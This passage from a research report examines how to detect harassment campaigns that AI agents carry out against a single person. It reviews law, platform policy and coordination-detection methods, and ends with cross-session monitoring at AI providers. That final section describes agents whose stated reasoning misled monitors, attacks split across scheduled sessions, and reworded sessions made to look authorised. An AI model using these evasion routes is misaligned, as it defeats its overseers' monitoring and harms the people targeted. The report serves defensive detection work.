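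Australia came closest to legislating on volume itself. An independent review proposed that the law define a "volumetric attack" and let the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, send notices to several platforms based on one complaint. It also proposed letting the Commissioner require a service to hand over information about a suspected attack, take specified steps and report back. These powers would have helped in the teacher's case, where the evidence is scattered.

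Australia's *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026) only "noted" these proposals, meaning the government had not reached a position on them. The government called the issue "complex, layered and continually evolving" and wanted to test any definition carefully with stakeholders. It also noted a proposal to consider the cumulative harm of online hate material when judging abuse of adults, but objected that cumulative harm is "an inherently subjective concept". Anyone writing a detection rule will face the same objection, even if the rule counts acts, because someone still has to decide how many are too many.

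The government promised to consider both ideas while drafting a general duty of care for online services. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), contains part of them. Under the draft, harm can come from "any combination of material and conduct", whether or not the person who experiences it uses the service. Services must protect people in Australia from conduct intended to cause serious harm by menacing or harassing an individual. The draft's list of online services includes those that let users generate material with AI and share it through other services, which would seem to cover many agents.

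But the duty concerns a company's systems. The Australian Government's *Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) says that services won't be liable for individual instances of harm, and that the regulator won't arbitrate for individuals outside the existing complaint schemes. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026. The House of Representatives had amended the bill by then, so the Act's wording may differ from the September draft.

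Ofcom (2025), the British communications regulator, chose guidance instead, setting out nine areas in which companies should improve the online safety of women and girls. The measures against pile-ons include tools for blocking or muting many accounts at once, according to Newswav's *Ofcom urges tech firms to tackle toxic online abuse of women*. The target uses these tools, so nobody has to decide whether the senders did anything wrong. The guidance is voluntary, though, according to SCL's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online* (2025). Ofcom also had abuse in mind, since the draft treated pile-ons as cases where women face abuse and threats of violence, according to Stylist's *Ofcom publishes practical steps to make online spaces safer* (2025).

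### Which rules would reach the teacher

In the earlier case, one operator with a grudge used 15 accounts to carry out 240 polite acts in 30 days through emails, reviews, public replies, complaints and sign-ups.

| Rule | What it needs besides repetition | Does it reach the case? |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, current policy | Abuse based on intrinsic attributes | No |
| Meta, repeated unwanted contact | Evidence that the contact is unwanted | Yes, for replies on Meta's own services |
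| Meta, mass harassment | Objectionable content, a listed target or a state network | Doubtful |
| US stalking law | Intent, and serious fear or substantial distress | Probably, if prosecutors can prove intent |
| UK 1997 Act | The operator knew or ought to have known | Probably |
| EU directive | Threats, or public insults made with other people | No |
| Australia, September draft | Intent to cause serious harm by harassing | Possibly, but it gives the teacher no individual ruling |
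| Ofcom guidance | Nothing, but it binds nobody | No |

Meta's mass-harassment rule is "doubtful" because its bullying policy protects a private adult who personally reports a post from "negative character or ability claims", except for criminal allegations and business reviews. A reply that calls the teacher's lessons disorganised is arguably such a claim. If the teacher reported it, the reply would break the rules for private individuals, and a mass of similar replies on the teacher's profile could then count as mass harassment, but replies that only asked questions would not.

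The two criminal statutes cover the whole case, mainly because they let a court add up acts on different channels and don't require any one of them to be abusive. Their threshold can be as low as two acts because a court then hears evidence about intent, distress and reasonableness. A detector can easily count 240 acts, but it has no witness statement from the teacher and no direct evidence of the operator's motives. If it applied the two-act threshold without the rest of the legal test, it would flag anyone who had ever sent a follow-up email.

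AI providers have their own usage policies and, unlike the platforms, can see the instructions behind the acts. But a ban on one kind of content, such as the OpenAI ban on scoring people that came up in the Doe case, doesn't cover 90 emails that score nobody. A general ban on harassment is hard to apply because a reviewer who sees only one of the 90 emails sees no harassment. To be useful against campaigns, a provider's policy has to state explicitly that acts from separate sessions count together, that the target need not be a customer, and that messages sent through someone else's service are still covered. Even a company with strong rules needs the third provision. Meta wrote its bullying policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and an email that its agent, Muse, sends to a school isn't on any of those services.

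### A draft rule

Putting the usable parts together, a detector could send activity to a human reviewer when all three of these conditions hold:

1. Within a set period, more than a set number of acts are addressed to one individual, concern that individual, or use that individual's name, on any channel.
2. The acts appear to come from one operator, or from operators following a common plan, however many accounts and sessions are involved.
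3. The operator carried on after the person asked for it to stop or had fully answered, or used several false names, or contacted employers, relatives or others with no part in the matter.

The reviewer then applies the British statute's test of whether the activity was reasonable in the circumstances. In practice, the reviewer looks for a purpose and checks whether the volume fits it. Finding out how a teacher marks late homework takes one email, so sending 90 needs some further explanation.

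The numbers in the first condition depend on how many alerts the reviewers can handle. The period should be long, because a 30-day window with a threshold of ten would have missed James Florence's roughly three messages a month. None of the statutes and policies above sets a time limit, which is sensible for a court, but a detector needs one, if only because companies can't keep records forever.

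The third condition is meant to reduce false alarms, but it would also exclude an operator who used a single real name, wrote only to the teacher and was never asked to stop. Many targets never reply, sometimes on the advice of the police or a lawyer. A rule-writer could drop the condition once the number of acts passes some very high threshold, on the assumption that hardly anyone has an innocent reason to contact one stranger 200 times.

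### Hard benign cases

The draft rule would still flag people who are doing nothing wrong. Whoever builds a detector should collect hard benign cases, which are legitimate activity that looks like a campaign, and test every version of the rule on them.

A reporter investigating a hospital manager might ask him for comment a dozen times over three weeks, by email, by phone and through the press office. She carries on after he declines, because a refusal is not a reason to drop a story. She also writes to his former colleagues and perhaps to his ex-wife. If an agent does some of this for her, she meets all three conditions. In her favour, she uses her own name, her questions change as she learns more, and she is working towards an article. The same problem arises with surveillance, and the EU directive's preamble lists "media monitoring and open-source intelligence" among legitimate reasons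 for watching someone.

Creditors look worse because their messages are repetitive by design, the debtor doesn't want them, and anyone could foresee the distress. A small landlord whose agent sends a reminder every three days for two months has sent 20, and the tenant may well have asked for them to stop. The reminders are reasonable because the tenant owes money, which a detector can't verify. But a creditor can also become a harasser, for instance by writing to the tenant's employer or continuing after payment, so exempting everyone who mentions an invoice would be a mistake.

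Many constituents writing to one official can look like a campaign against that person. Suppose a residents' group sets up an agent that writes to a town councillor about a road closure on behalf of 400 people who have each agreed to it. The AI provider sees one operator sending 400 messages to one person. The third condition should clear the group, since the names are real and the messages go to the right office, unless the councillor has already answered. For other cases like this, it is safer to raise the threshold for people in public roles than to exempt all messages to officials about their official work. That exemption would also cover the teacher's tormentor, because marking homework is a teacher's official work and a state school teacher is a public employee. The threshold could also rise with the power of the role, so that it is higher for a minister than for a teacher.

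A campaign by unpaid workers looks most like the invented one. Fifteen kitchen staff whose employer owes them two months' wages may agree in a group chat to post reviews, write to the owner and complain to the labour office. A detector would register 15 accounts, several channels, a common plan and one target. Unlike the invented campaign, this one involves 15 real people, each with a claim, who would presumably stop if the owner paid. A receiving service can check some of this by looking at the accounts' age and other activity. If the workers opened new accounts to avoid reprisals, that check would count against them.

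When many strangers are angry at one person, their messages can together harm that person even though each sender's conduct is benign. Suppose a video of someone shouting at a waiter spreads overnight and 3,000 people each send that person one rude but lawful message. No sender has acted twice, so nobody has pursued a course of conduct under the British or American law, and the draft rule's second condition fails because there is no common plan. Yet the person in the video suffers far more than the teacher. The remedy should come from the receiving service rather than the operator. The service could, for example, hold back messages from strangers without accusing any of the 3,000.

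People who report harassment also belong in the test set. A woman whose ex-boyfriend is stalking her may report him to four platforms, the police and his employer, and may use an agent to keep track of the evidence. In the data, she is an operator with many complaints about one target. A rule that exempted complaints would protect her, but it would also have protected the Vietnamese network. A reviewer would have to check whether the complaints were true, which takes time.

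### The free-expression objection

Civil libertarians have good reason to dislike rules of this kind, because the sender was free to send each message in the campaign. People also can't tell from a rule against "repeated unwanted contact" which email will break it, as they could with a list of banned words. Ordinary people get answers from those with power over them by persisting, and the powerful are well placed to call that harassment.

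Australia's opposition made a version of this argument against the duty of care. The Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* objected that the draft had "inadequate safeguards for free speech and journalism" and gave the communications minister too much power. The second complaint has some basis, because the September draft let the minister add any combination of material and conduct to the list of serious harms by legislative instrument, if satisfied that it might cause serious harm. The minister could in principle have used that power to define a volumetric attack without a vote on a new Act.

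The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) described the bill's protections as narrow and was more concerned about what they left out, including risks to democracy and media freedom. The bill that went to the Senate also had a category of excluded material, and the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) discusses public interest material under that heading. Excluding public interest material helps a newspaper more than a tenant with a grievance, whose emails may be of interest only to the landlord.

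One better reply than pointing to exemptions is that the law has judged patterns for decades without stopping people from writing to their councillors, because the legal test is what a reasonable person would have realised. Almost everyone who sends a stranger a fortieth unanswered message knows that something is wrong. Most of the uncertainty is about earlier messages, such as the tenth, and a company can deal with that by warning the sender before it does anything else.

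A second reply is that a pattern rule can be more neutral about viewpoint than a content rule, because it doesn't need to take a position on what the messages argue. Gleicher stresses that Meta did not ban all V_V content when it removed the V_V network. People could still oppose vaccination on Facebook, but they could not organise to swamp a doctor's page. The rule is more neutral only if the company applies it evenly, and Caraballo complains that Meta did not.

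I think the most useful reply is to distinguish speaking to someone from speaking about them, and that a rule-writer should build on this distinction.

An unwilling recipient learns nothing from the fortieth email, and nobody else reads it. A critical review or article can inform other people, and the person it criticises has no general right to be spared it. Meta's policy partly reflects this distinction by giving extra protection to inboxes and profiles. Under the draft rule, reviews and articles would add to a count but couldn't set off an alarm by themselves. The teacher would lose little protection, because 180 of the 240 acts aren't reviews.

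None of this deals fully with powerful people who are classed as private individuals. Meta's definition of a public figure covers state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with over a million followers and people with substantial news coverage. The mayor of a small town may fit none of these categories, and could then report a blogger's posts as negative claims about ability and the blogger's weekly questions as repeated unwanted contact. Meta's reviewers would then apply a rule meant for private individuals to someone who controls a public budget. A rule based on the target's role in the dispute, instead of their fame, would handle the mayor better, although a reviewer would have to read the messages to determine that role.

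## Linking scattered acts to one target and one operator

The draft rule counts acts that concern one person and come from one operator. A receiving service's records list accounts, addresses and pages, so the service has to work out which entries concern the same person (the join by target) and which accounts act together (the join by operator). Most of the well-known methods for the join by operator come from efforts to catch sellers of fake popularity, who behave differently from someone with a grudge.

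### Recognising the target

The schoolteacher could appear in a service's data in at least six ways.

| What the service sees | Why it may point to the teacher | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A tag in a public reply | It links to the teacher's account | The account name may have changed hands |
| A full name | The text names the teacher | Other people have the same name |
| A nickname or description, such as "the Year 9 maths teacher" | Pupils and parents know who it means | Software needs local knowledge to resolve it |
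| An email to the school's inbox | The teacher works there | Most mail to the school concerns someone else |
| A page on a review site | The page is about the teacher or the school | Reviews of the school may be about any member of staff |
| A sign-up form | The teacher's name is on it | The name is in the sender's field, so the teacher looks like the author |

Tags can come to point to the wrong person, though they seem the safest way to identify a target. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes how a Twitter user could give up an account name and someone else could take it, after which old tags led to the new holder. A detector should therefore store the permanent account number behind a tag when the post appears.

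Relying on names can merge different people into one target or split one target into several. Suppose 200 people share the teacher's name and each is mentioned online twice a month. A system that matches on the name alone will count them as one person with 400 mentions, who appears to be targeted far more heavily than the teacher. If the system instead files the teacher's emails, reviews, replies and complaints under four different people, it counts 90, 60, 50 and 40 acts, so no count reaches the alarm threshold of 100.

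A reasonable compromise is to require a second matching detail, such as the school, the subject or the town, before adding an act to someone's count. A service can keep weaker matches in a separate list for a reviewer. Language models make matching easier because they can infer whom an email is about from its text, but using them this way means scanning a lot of innocent mail. The service can reduce that scanning by letting people who report harassment list the names, pages and addresses that refer to them.

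The join should also include acts that aren't addressed to the target, as the British statute does. Wikipedia's harassment policy covers actions meant for the target to notice "even when no direct communication takes place", which would include a review that the teacher is bound to read.

### Early methods for finding accounts that act together

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) argues that a spammer who sells Facebook Likes has a limited supply of accounts and must reuse them, so the same accounts will Like the same Pages at about the same time. The paper calls this lockstep behaviour. A group is in lockstep if it has at least *n* accounts, every account in it has Liked the same *m* or more Pages, and the group's Likes for each of these Pages all fall within a window of length 2Δ*t*.

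Each Page has its own time window. If a group Likes one Page in January and another in July, both count, so waiting between jobs doesn't help the spammer. A looser version of the definition also includes accounts that match on only a set share of the Pages.

Finding every such group in a network of Facebook's size is computationally infeasible, so CopyCatch starts from randomly chosen Likes and alternates between two steps. It shifts the time windows to capture more accounts, then swaps Pages in or out to capture more of those accounts' Likes. It stops when neither step improves the result.

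Facebook kept its real limits secret, but Beutel and colleagues give an example in which 20 accounts may not Like the same five Pages if the Likes on each Page fall within one week. A spammer with 1,000 accounts could use all of them on four Pages. From the fifth Page on, no more than 19 of them could Like each Page in any week without breaking the rule. That is fewer than three Likes a day per Page, a much tighter limit than a company could impose on a single user.

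Beutel and colleagues investigated 22 of the clusters CopyCatch had caught and found that all were deceitful. Only five came from fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions were behind 13, and the other four involved malware, stolen passwords or trickery. Most of the clusters therefore seem to have consisted of real people's accounts, whose owners may have known nothing about the activity. A service that finds accounts acting together has not necessarily found the operator's own accounts.

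CopyCatch doesn't fit a campaign against one person because it needs several objects. With *m* set to one, its definition would match any Page that 20 people Liked in the same week. A social network could solve this by treating each of the teacher's posts as a separate object. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) mentions a toolkit that treats tweets this way, linking accounts that reply to the same one.

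SynchroTrap, which Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, also handles actions that an account can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. It works in five steps:

1. Record each action as an account, a time and an object. The object is something the attacker can't easily vary, such as the account being followed or the IP address (the number of an internet connection) that the action came from.
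2. Count two accounts' actions as a match if they have the same object and happen within a set time of each other, for example one hour.
3. Divide the number of matches by the number of distinct actions, counting each matched pair once. This is the Jaccard similarity, which runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).
4. Link every pair of accounts above a chosen similarity, and treat each connected set of accounts as a cluster.
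5. Discard small clusters.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and confirmed at least 99% as malicious in each of SynchroTrap's five uses. Facebook had not previously detected about 1.9 million of the accounts, although two of the five uses had no earlier system for comparison.

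Those figures show that SynchroTrap was rarely wrong about large groups, but they don't measure how many groups it missed. The security team set the minimum cluster size at 200 accounts because almost all accounts in larger clusters were malicious. That minimum would have excluded the teacher's 15 accounts.

The method also depends on attackers having a financial reason to act quickly. Cao and colleagues explain that attackers act in bursts partly because they pay for computers by the hour and sell followers with a delivery date. The person harassing the teacher has no customer to deliver to, so they can let an agent take all month.

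Pacheco and colleagues turned these ideas into a general method. An analyst chooses a trace that independent people would be unlikely to share, such as an image, a sequence of hashtags or a mention of some user. Software then connects each account to its traces, links accounts that share unusually many, drops the weaker links and picks out the groups that remain. CopyCatch and SynchroTrap can be seen as versions of this method that use particular traces.

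The recipe works better for private targets if it gives less weight to common traces, since it isn't suspicious for many accounts to mention the same celebrity. Suppose a network has a million active accounts, of which 200,000 mention a pop star and 20 mention the teacher. The usual weight is ln(total accounts / accounts that share the trace), which is 1.6 for the pop star and 10.8 for the teacher. Two accounts that both mention the teacher are therefore linked much more strongly than two that both mention the pop star.

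Another refinement, excluding accounts with little activity, would make the teacher's tormentor harder to detect. Pacheco and colleagues excluded such accounts because a few posts can coincide by chance. Depending on the case, they required at least five tweets with images, eight tweets or ten retweets. The tormentor averages only 3.3 public replies per account in a month.

In two of the three cases where they could measure automation, most of the coordinated accounts had bot scores typical of humans. A bot detector is therefore a poor substitute for a coordination detector, and it would be even less useful where ordinary people use agents to write their mail.

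### The teacher's accounts, compared in pairs

SynchroTrap's similarity measure shows why acts have to be joined by target first. Suppose two of the 15 accounts, A and B, each perform 16 acts in the campaign and four unrelated ones, such as reviewing a café. The example assumes for now that one service can see everything both accounts do.

| Where the act goes | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
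| School office's inbox | 6 | 0 |
| Head teacher's inbox | 0 | 6 |
| Teacher's page on one review site | 4 | 0 |
| School's page on another, naming the teacher | 0 | 4 |
| Replies to the teacher's posts | 3 | 3 |
| Complaints to the education office | 3 | 0 |
| Sign-ups in the teacher's name | 0 | 3 |
| Unrelated | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

The similarity is the number of matches divided by (20 + 20 − matches), so it depends almost entirely on what counts as a match.

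| Accounts compared | What counts as a match | Matches | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Same or nearly the same text | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | Same destination, any time in the month | 3 | 0.08 |
| A and B | Same person concerned, within an hour | About 1 | 0.03 |
| A and B | Same person concerned, any time in the month | 16 | 0.67 |
| Two real parents who each wrote about the teacher once | Same person concerned, any time in the month | 1 | 0.03 |

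Grouping the acts by text finds nothing because the agent words each act differently, and grouping them by destination finds only the replies to the teacher's posts. If the service recognises that all 32 campaign acts concern the teacher and also drops the one-hour window, accounts A and B look very similar. If it keeps the window, they score no higher than two parents who have never met. If all 15 accounts behave like A and B, each of the 105 possible pairs passes a threshold of 0.5, and the accounts form a single cluster.

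This result depends on A and B sending few unrelated messages. If they were real mailboxes whose owners each sent 400 a month, the similarity would be 16 divided by 816, or 0.02. The service could compare only messages about the teacher, which would raise the score to 1. But two parents who had each written once would also score 1, so the service would need a minimum number of acts as well.

Hooi, Shin and colleagues later addressed this kind of dilution in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*. They designed FRAUDAR to detect accounts that hide among ordinary activity. In a Twitter network with 1.47 billion follower links, it found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had tweets showing that they used services that sell followers. A group of only fifteen accounts would give the method a much weaker signal.

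No receiving service has the complete table, either. The school's mail host can't tell whether a sender writes to anyone else, and a social network has only about three replies per account to analyze.

### What changes when a language model writes the text

The early methods rely on accounts being suspiciously similar. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns that groups of AI agents can pursue a shared goal while varying tone and content, which removes much of that similarity. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) is the best recent test of how much similarity remains.

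Researchers collected about a million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service, most of them about wars and geopolitics. They added fictional campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels, written by a language model. Because they knew which channels were fake, they could measure how well each detector ranked fakes above real ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

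| What the detector compares | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00, if the channels copy one another | 0.36–0.53, if the model rewords each post |
| Timing | 0.95–0.97, if they post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54, if they spread posts over six hours |
| Shared words | 0.86–0.93, if reworded posts name a distinctive organisation | 0.74–0.80, if the claims are vague |
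| Meaning | 1.00, at four campaign posts per channel per day | 0.87–0.94, at one vague post per day |

Despite the score of 0.87, an analyst who reviewed the ten most suspicious channels in the quiet campaigns would have found at most one fake, because there were many more real channels than fake ones. The teacher's harasser is even quieter, with each account posting one public reply every nine days.

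The errors were also uneven across types of channel. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the meaning detector to catch 80% of the fakes in the hardest campaign, it wrongly flagged about 17% of real channels. It flagged 30% of real channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the percentages are imprecise. The differences are probably because channels that relay the same news agencies resemble one another, so the detector flags them as a campaign.

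The test provides little direct evidence about harassment, because its campaigns spread rumours about invented organisations and events, and no detector grouped posts by the person they concerned. But rewording weakened detection by shared words less when the posts had to mention a distinctive name. An operator can have an agent rephrase a complaint about the teacher 90 times, but most versions still have to make clear which teacher the complaint is about. The target is the only thing an operator can't vary without abandoning the campaign, so it is the best key for a first search.

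Too much variety in an account's behaviour may even be a clue. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) measured how much accounts changed their behaviour over time. The accounts in one set of coordinated bots looked normal individually but behaved much like one another, and they changed topics more than humans did. Accounts in some state-run campaigns differed only slightly from ordinary ones, which the study links partly to campaigns that employ real people.

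Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tried their detectors in a simulated Telegram where a language model wrote every channel, both innocent and fake. All the detectors failed, because the innocent channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real Telegram channels. To catch 80% of the fakes, the detector that compared meaning had to flag more than half of the innocent channels. The simulation used a single model, so it exaggerates the problem. Still, as more people let agents write their letters, similar wording will become weaker evidence that two letters came from the same sender.

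### Choosing a linking key

The join by operator needs a linking key unrelated to the teacher. Using the target for both joins, as the comparison of A and B did, is circular. If a service collects every account that has written about the teacher, those accounts will share a target whether or not one person runs them. Fifteen real parents who each wrote 16 times would also score 0.67.

| Linking key | What it can reveal | Who else would match |
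|---|---|---|
| IP address | Accounts that use one connection | Everyone in an office, or on one cloud service |
| Browser cookie or device | Accounts that use one machine | A family, or users of a library computer |
| Date and details of registration | Accounts opened in a batch | Parents who join a site after a school meeting |
| Timing | A shared schedule | People reacting to the same news |
| Wording | A shared author or template | Members of a group that supplies a template, or users of the same AI model |

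Keys that ignore content can work well for linking acts to one operator. *EVILCOHORT* (2015) detected accounts controlled by botnets (networks of hijacked computers) on a webmail service and four social networks, even if the accounts had posted nothing malicious. But an IP address can be a misleading key because many users may share it. Cao and colleagues found that most addresses on Facebook had fewer than 100 users, but a few had more than 100,000 a day. Some of the malicious traffic came from cloud services such as Amazon's. An agent that runs on an AI provider's servers may also share its address with many innocent customers.

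Registration records look promising because nobody can change them later. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared two ways of classifying 2,432 Twitter accounts as bots or humans. A classifier that used only account history and profile details, such as account age and follower counts, scored 0.98 on the same kind of ranking scale, and one that used text scored 0.83. When Katyal rewrote the bots' tweets to look more human, the text classifier got worse and the other did as well as before.

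That last result was guaranteed, since rewriting a tweet doesn't change the age of the account. The data were also old, and the accounts were easy to classify because Twitter had verified 46% of the humans but only 1% of the bots. An agent that writes from its owner's ten-year-old mailbox would pass as human on every measure. Account history is more useful for comparing accounts with one another. For instance, OpenAI's investigators found five Bluesky accounts impersonating the dissident Hui Bo, all created on the same day.

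A service should link acts by target before linking them by operator, because this makes weak evidence about the operator much stronger. On a site that has grown steadily to a million accounts over five years, about 550 accounts will share any given registration date by chance. Suppose 40 accounts have written about the teacher. On average, about 0.04 of them would have registered in any given two-day period, so finding 12 would be remarkable. Starting with the target also takes less computing, since a million accounts make about 500 billion pairs and 40 make 780. SynchroTrap saves work in the same way by comparing only accounts that share an object.

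Pacheco and colleagues note that combining keys, by requiring two kinds of trace at once, reduces false alarms. *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* describes another approach, a classifier that judges a batch of accounts registered by one person as a whole, because any single account may have a believable name and profile.

### Following a topic or following a person

Research on bullying is closer to the teacher's problem than research on spam is. Computer scientists who study cyberbullying often classify a whole "session", meaning a post and the comments under it rather than one run of an agent, instead of a single comment. This makes repetition visible, and comments are easy to link by target because the post's author is usually the presumed victim. But a session covers one thread on one site, and such classifiers generally learn from comments that people have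 labelled as aggressive. Fifty civil questions spread across the teacher's posts would give them little to learn from.

Wikipedia's volunteers have more experience with conduct in which each act is acceptable on its own. Their harassment policy defines "hounding" as singling out editors and following them from page to page to confront them or obstruct their work, with the apparent aim of causing distress. The policy acknowledges that the individual edits may not be disruptive, and Wikipedia's page on user interaction investigations likewise notes that a pattern over a long period may be clearly disruptive even when no single interaction is.

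Hounding is hard to identify because good editors also follow people around. If someone has added advertising to one article, a conscientious volunteer checks that person's other edits, and the policy recommends doing so. Repeated formal complaints can also be legitimate, but they can be hounding if they have no merit. The difference is whether the follower has a constructive reason, which the edit log doesn't record.

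Wikipedia has tools that help a human judge whether scattered edits are aimed at one person. The Interaction Timeline, for example, takes two usernames and lists in chronological order their edits to every page both have edited. It shows who got to each page first, but someone must already suspect a problem between the two users to know which names to enter.

*Analyze editor-editor interactions for instances of wikihounding*, a research task on Wikimedia Phabricator, proposed a test that could automatically check how many different topics two editors repeatedly clash over. Two editors who argue only about railway articles probably disagree about railways, but if one also reverts the other's edits on cookery and medieval poetry, the dispute seems to be about the person. The task was a plan for a study, so it isn't evidence that the test works.

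The idea applies well to the teacher's case. The 15 accounts ask about homework, criticise the lessons, question the teacher's qualifications and sign the teacher up for a training course, so the subject keeps changing around the same person. The unpaid kitchen staff also target one person, but everything they send concerns two months' wages. A reporter investigating a hospital manager is harder to clear because her questions may cover his budget, his hiring and his previous job. The test is probably best for deciding which cases a reviewer sees first.

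### Genuine crowds also act in step

None of these methods can distinguish a conspiracy from a social movement. Pacheco and colleagues point out that social movements also coordinate their hashtags to raise awareness. When they looked for accounts sharing the same images during the 2019 Hong Kong protests, they found three clusters totaling 315 accounts, one supporting the protests and two opposing them. The method couldn't show which accounts, if any, were deceptive. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) also notes that not every coordinated pattern comes from manipulation.

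One of their examples closely resembles an agent campaign. An app called Backfire Trump tweeted at Donald Trump on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. On a single day in October 2018, the hashtag method linked 404 accounts that had posted through the app, the largest group it found that day. The accounts shared a target, a schedule and software, but they were also part of a political protest against a sitting president. A service that removed them as a harassment network would have silenced that protest.

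A detector would also wrongly link the kitchen staff to one operator, based on three keys. They share a target, they may all use the restaurant's wifi, and any new accounts they opened may date from the same week. A reviewer who read the messages might see that they describe 15 different sets of unpaid shifts.

Developers can measure how often a detector wrongly flags innocent accounts before they release it. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard tests of bot detectors give inflated scores because they choose innocent accounts at random, and most of those are easy to distinguish from bots. It recommends testing on people who post as often as bots but don't coordinate. A test set for campaigns against one person should also include people who coordinate for legitimate reasons.

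A campaign can also lead real people to repeat its claims. In the simulated Telegram, Antonakaki and Ioannidis let some innocent channels read the fake ones. Some of these channels repeated a planted rumour in their own words within a day of seeing it, and the detectors then flagged many of them as part of the campaign. In the teacher's case, a parent who reads a dozen bad reviews might sincerely write another. If the review site then deletes the whole cluster, it removes that parent's review along with the agent's.

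## Monitoring across sessions at the AI provider

An AI provider has evidence that never reaches a mail host or a review site. Its servers handle the operator's instructions, the drafts the agent discards, the tool calls that send each message, and the replies the agent reads. In the schoolteacher's case, the school's mail host has 90 emails from strangers. The provider may also have the instruction that prompted them, the list of 15 accounts, and the school's answer about late homework, which the agent read before it asked again.

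Monitors can catch more harmful tasks when they see an agent's instructions and reasoning as well as its actions. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI monitors that watch agents operating a computer. In one task, an agent had to copy someone's photos into an upload folder so that they could be stolen later. A monitor that saw only the copying commands judged the task harmless, while one that also saw the instruction and the agent's reasoning flagged it. Across agents built on nine models, a monitor based on Claude 4 Sonnet caught an average of 76% of harmful tasks with this extra information and 68% without it. The comparison is slightly uneven because the 68% leaves out tasks that the agent refused immediately.

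An agent's stated reasons can also mislead a monitor. When the task was to overheat a processor and force a shutdown, a monitor given the agent's reasoning classified the activity as a routine stress test, while a monitor given only the commands flagged it.

A provider loses most of its advantage if it checks each session separately. Suppose the operator states the goal once, and a scheduler then starts a new session for every act. The session on day 20 may contain only a few notes and an instruction to send the next email. Checking that session alone would give the provider little more information than the school has.

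### Summaries of summaries

Sumers and colleagues designed a system at Anthropic that looks beyond single interactions. They call it hierarchical summarization, and it has two stages:

1. A model reads one interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), and reduces it to a few hundred. The summary covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language used.
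2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It reports on the kinds of use, analyses possible harms and cites interactions that illustrate them.

The prompt also defines several tiers of harm, and the model assigns each report to one so that human reviewers see the most worrying reports. If a reviewer agrees that a report looks worrying, they then open the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is a sensible precaution because the model selected the cited interactions.

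In the click-farm example, three hundred summaries of single clicks would together show someone clicking all day. The model can also flag harms that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic's system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions hadn't mentioned them. This would help detect harassment, which takes too many forms to list.

Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. A campaign detector depends mainly on the reports on whole patterns of use, which are harder to grade. Sumers and colleagues call these reports highly reliable in practice and say they measured them against reviewers' decisions, but give no figures.

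At 300 tokens each, summaries of the 240 sessions in the teacher's case would total 72,000 tokens, which a current model can read at once. But a summary such as "emailed a school about its homework policy" could describe any school, so the model would have to record whom each act concerns. A busy customer account would also scatter the acts across batches. If the account had another 20,000 unrelated interactions and the model read 300 summaries at a time, it would need about 67 batches, each with fewer than four acts concerning the teacher on average.

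Tian and colleagues tried the same summarization technique on their harmful computer tasks. Their monitors had averaged 77% accuracy without it. Summarization improved performance by up to 13%, but they still considered the monitors unreliable. The result is weak evidence about campaigns, because each test covered a single task of at most 15 steps, and the tasks, such as disabling a firewall, were harmful in themselves. They also calculated the success rate only on malicious tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

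### Reading the whole history or only 50 messages

Since some models can now read a million tokens at once, a provider could skip the summaries and give a model an operator's entire history. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this idea with the benchmark CSTM-Bench, which has two sets of 54 invented histories. Each set contains one example of each of 26 attack types, 14 histories of ordinary work and 14 hard benign cases. Every agent's job description includes explicit prohibitions, which determine what counts as a violation.

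Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- **The single-session judge** reads each session separately and flags the history if any session breaks the rules.
- **The full-log reader** receives every message in order and gives one verdict.
- **The bounded memory** ranks messages by how surprising they are, keeps the top 50 and shows the model only those.

The two sets have the same structure, but in one of them another model had reworded suspicious sessions to sound like authorised work.

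| Detector | Attacks caught, original set (of 26) | Attacks caught, reworded set (of 26) | Reworded attacks with no suspicious session (of 12) | False alarms on hard benign cases (of 14) | False alarms on ordinary work (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session judge | 26 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Full-log reader | 23 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Bounded memory | 25 | 19 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The full-log reader seems to have missed the attacks because they were mixed in with innocent messages. In six of the reworded attacks, the single-session judge flagged at least one session, but the full-log reader did not flag the full history containing that session. Even the longest history filled less than 15% of the model's context window, so a longer window would not fix this.

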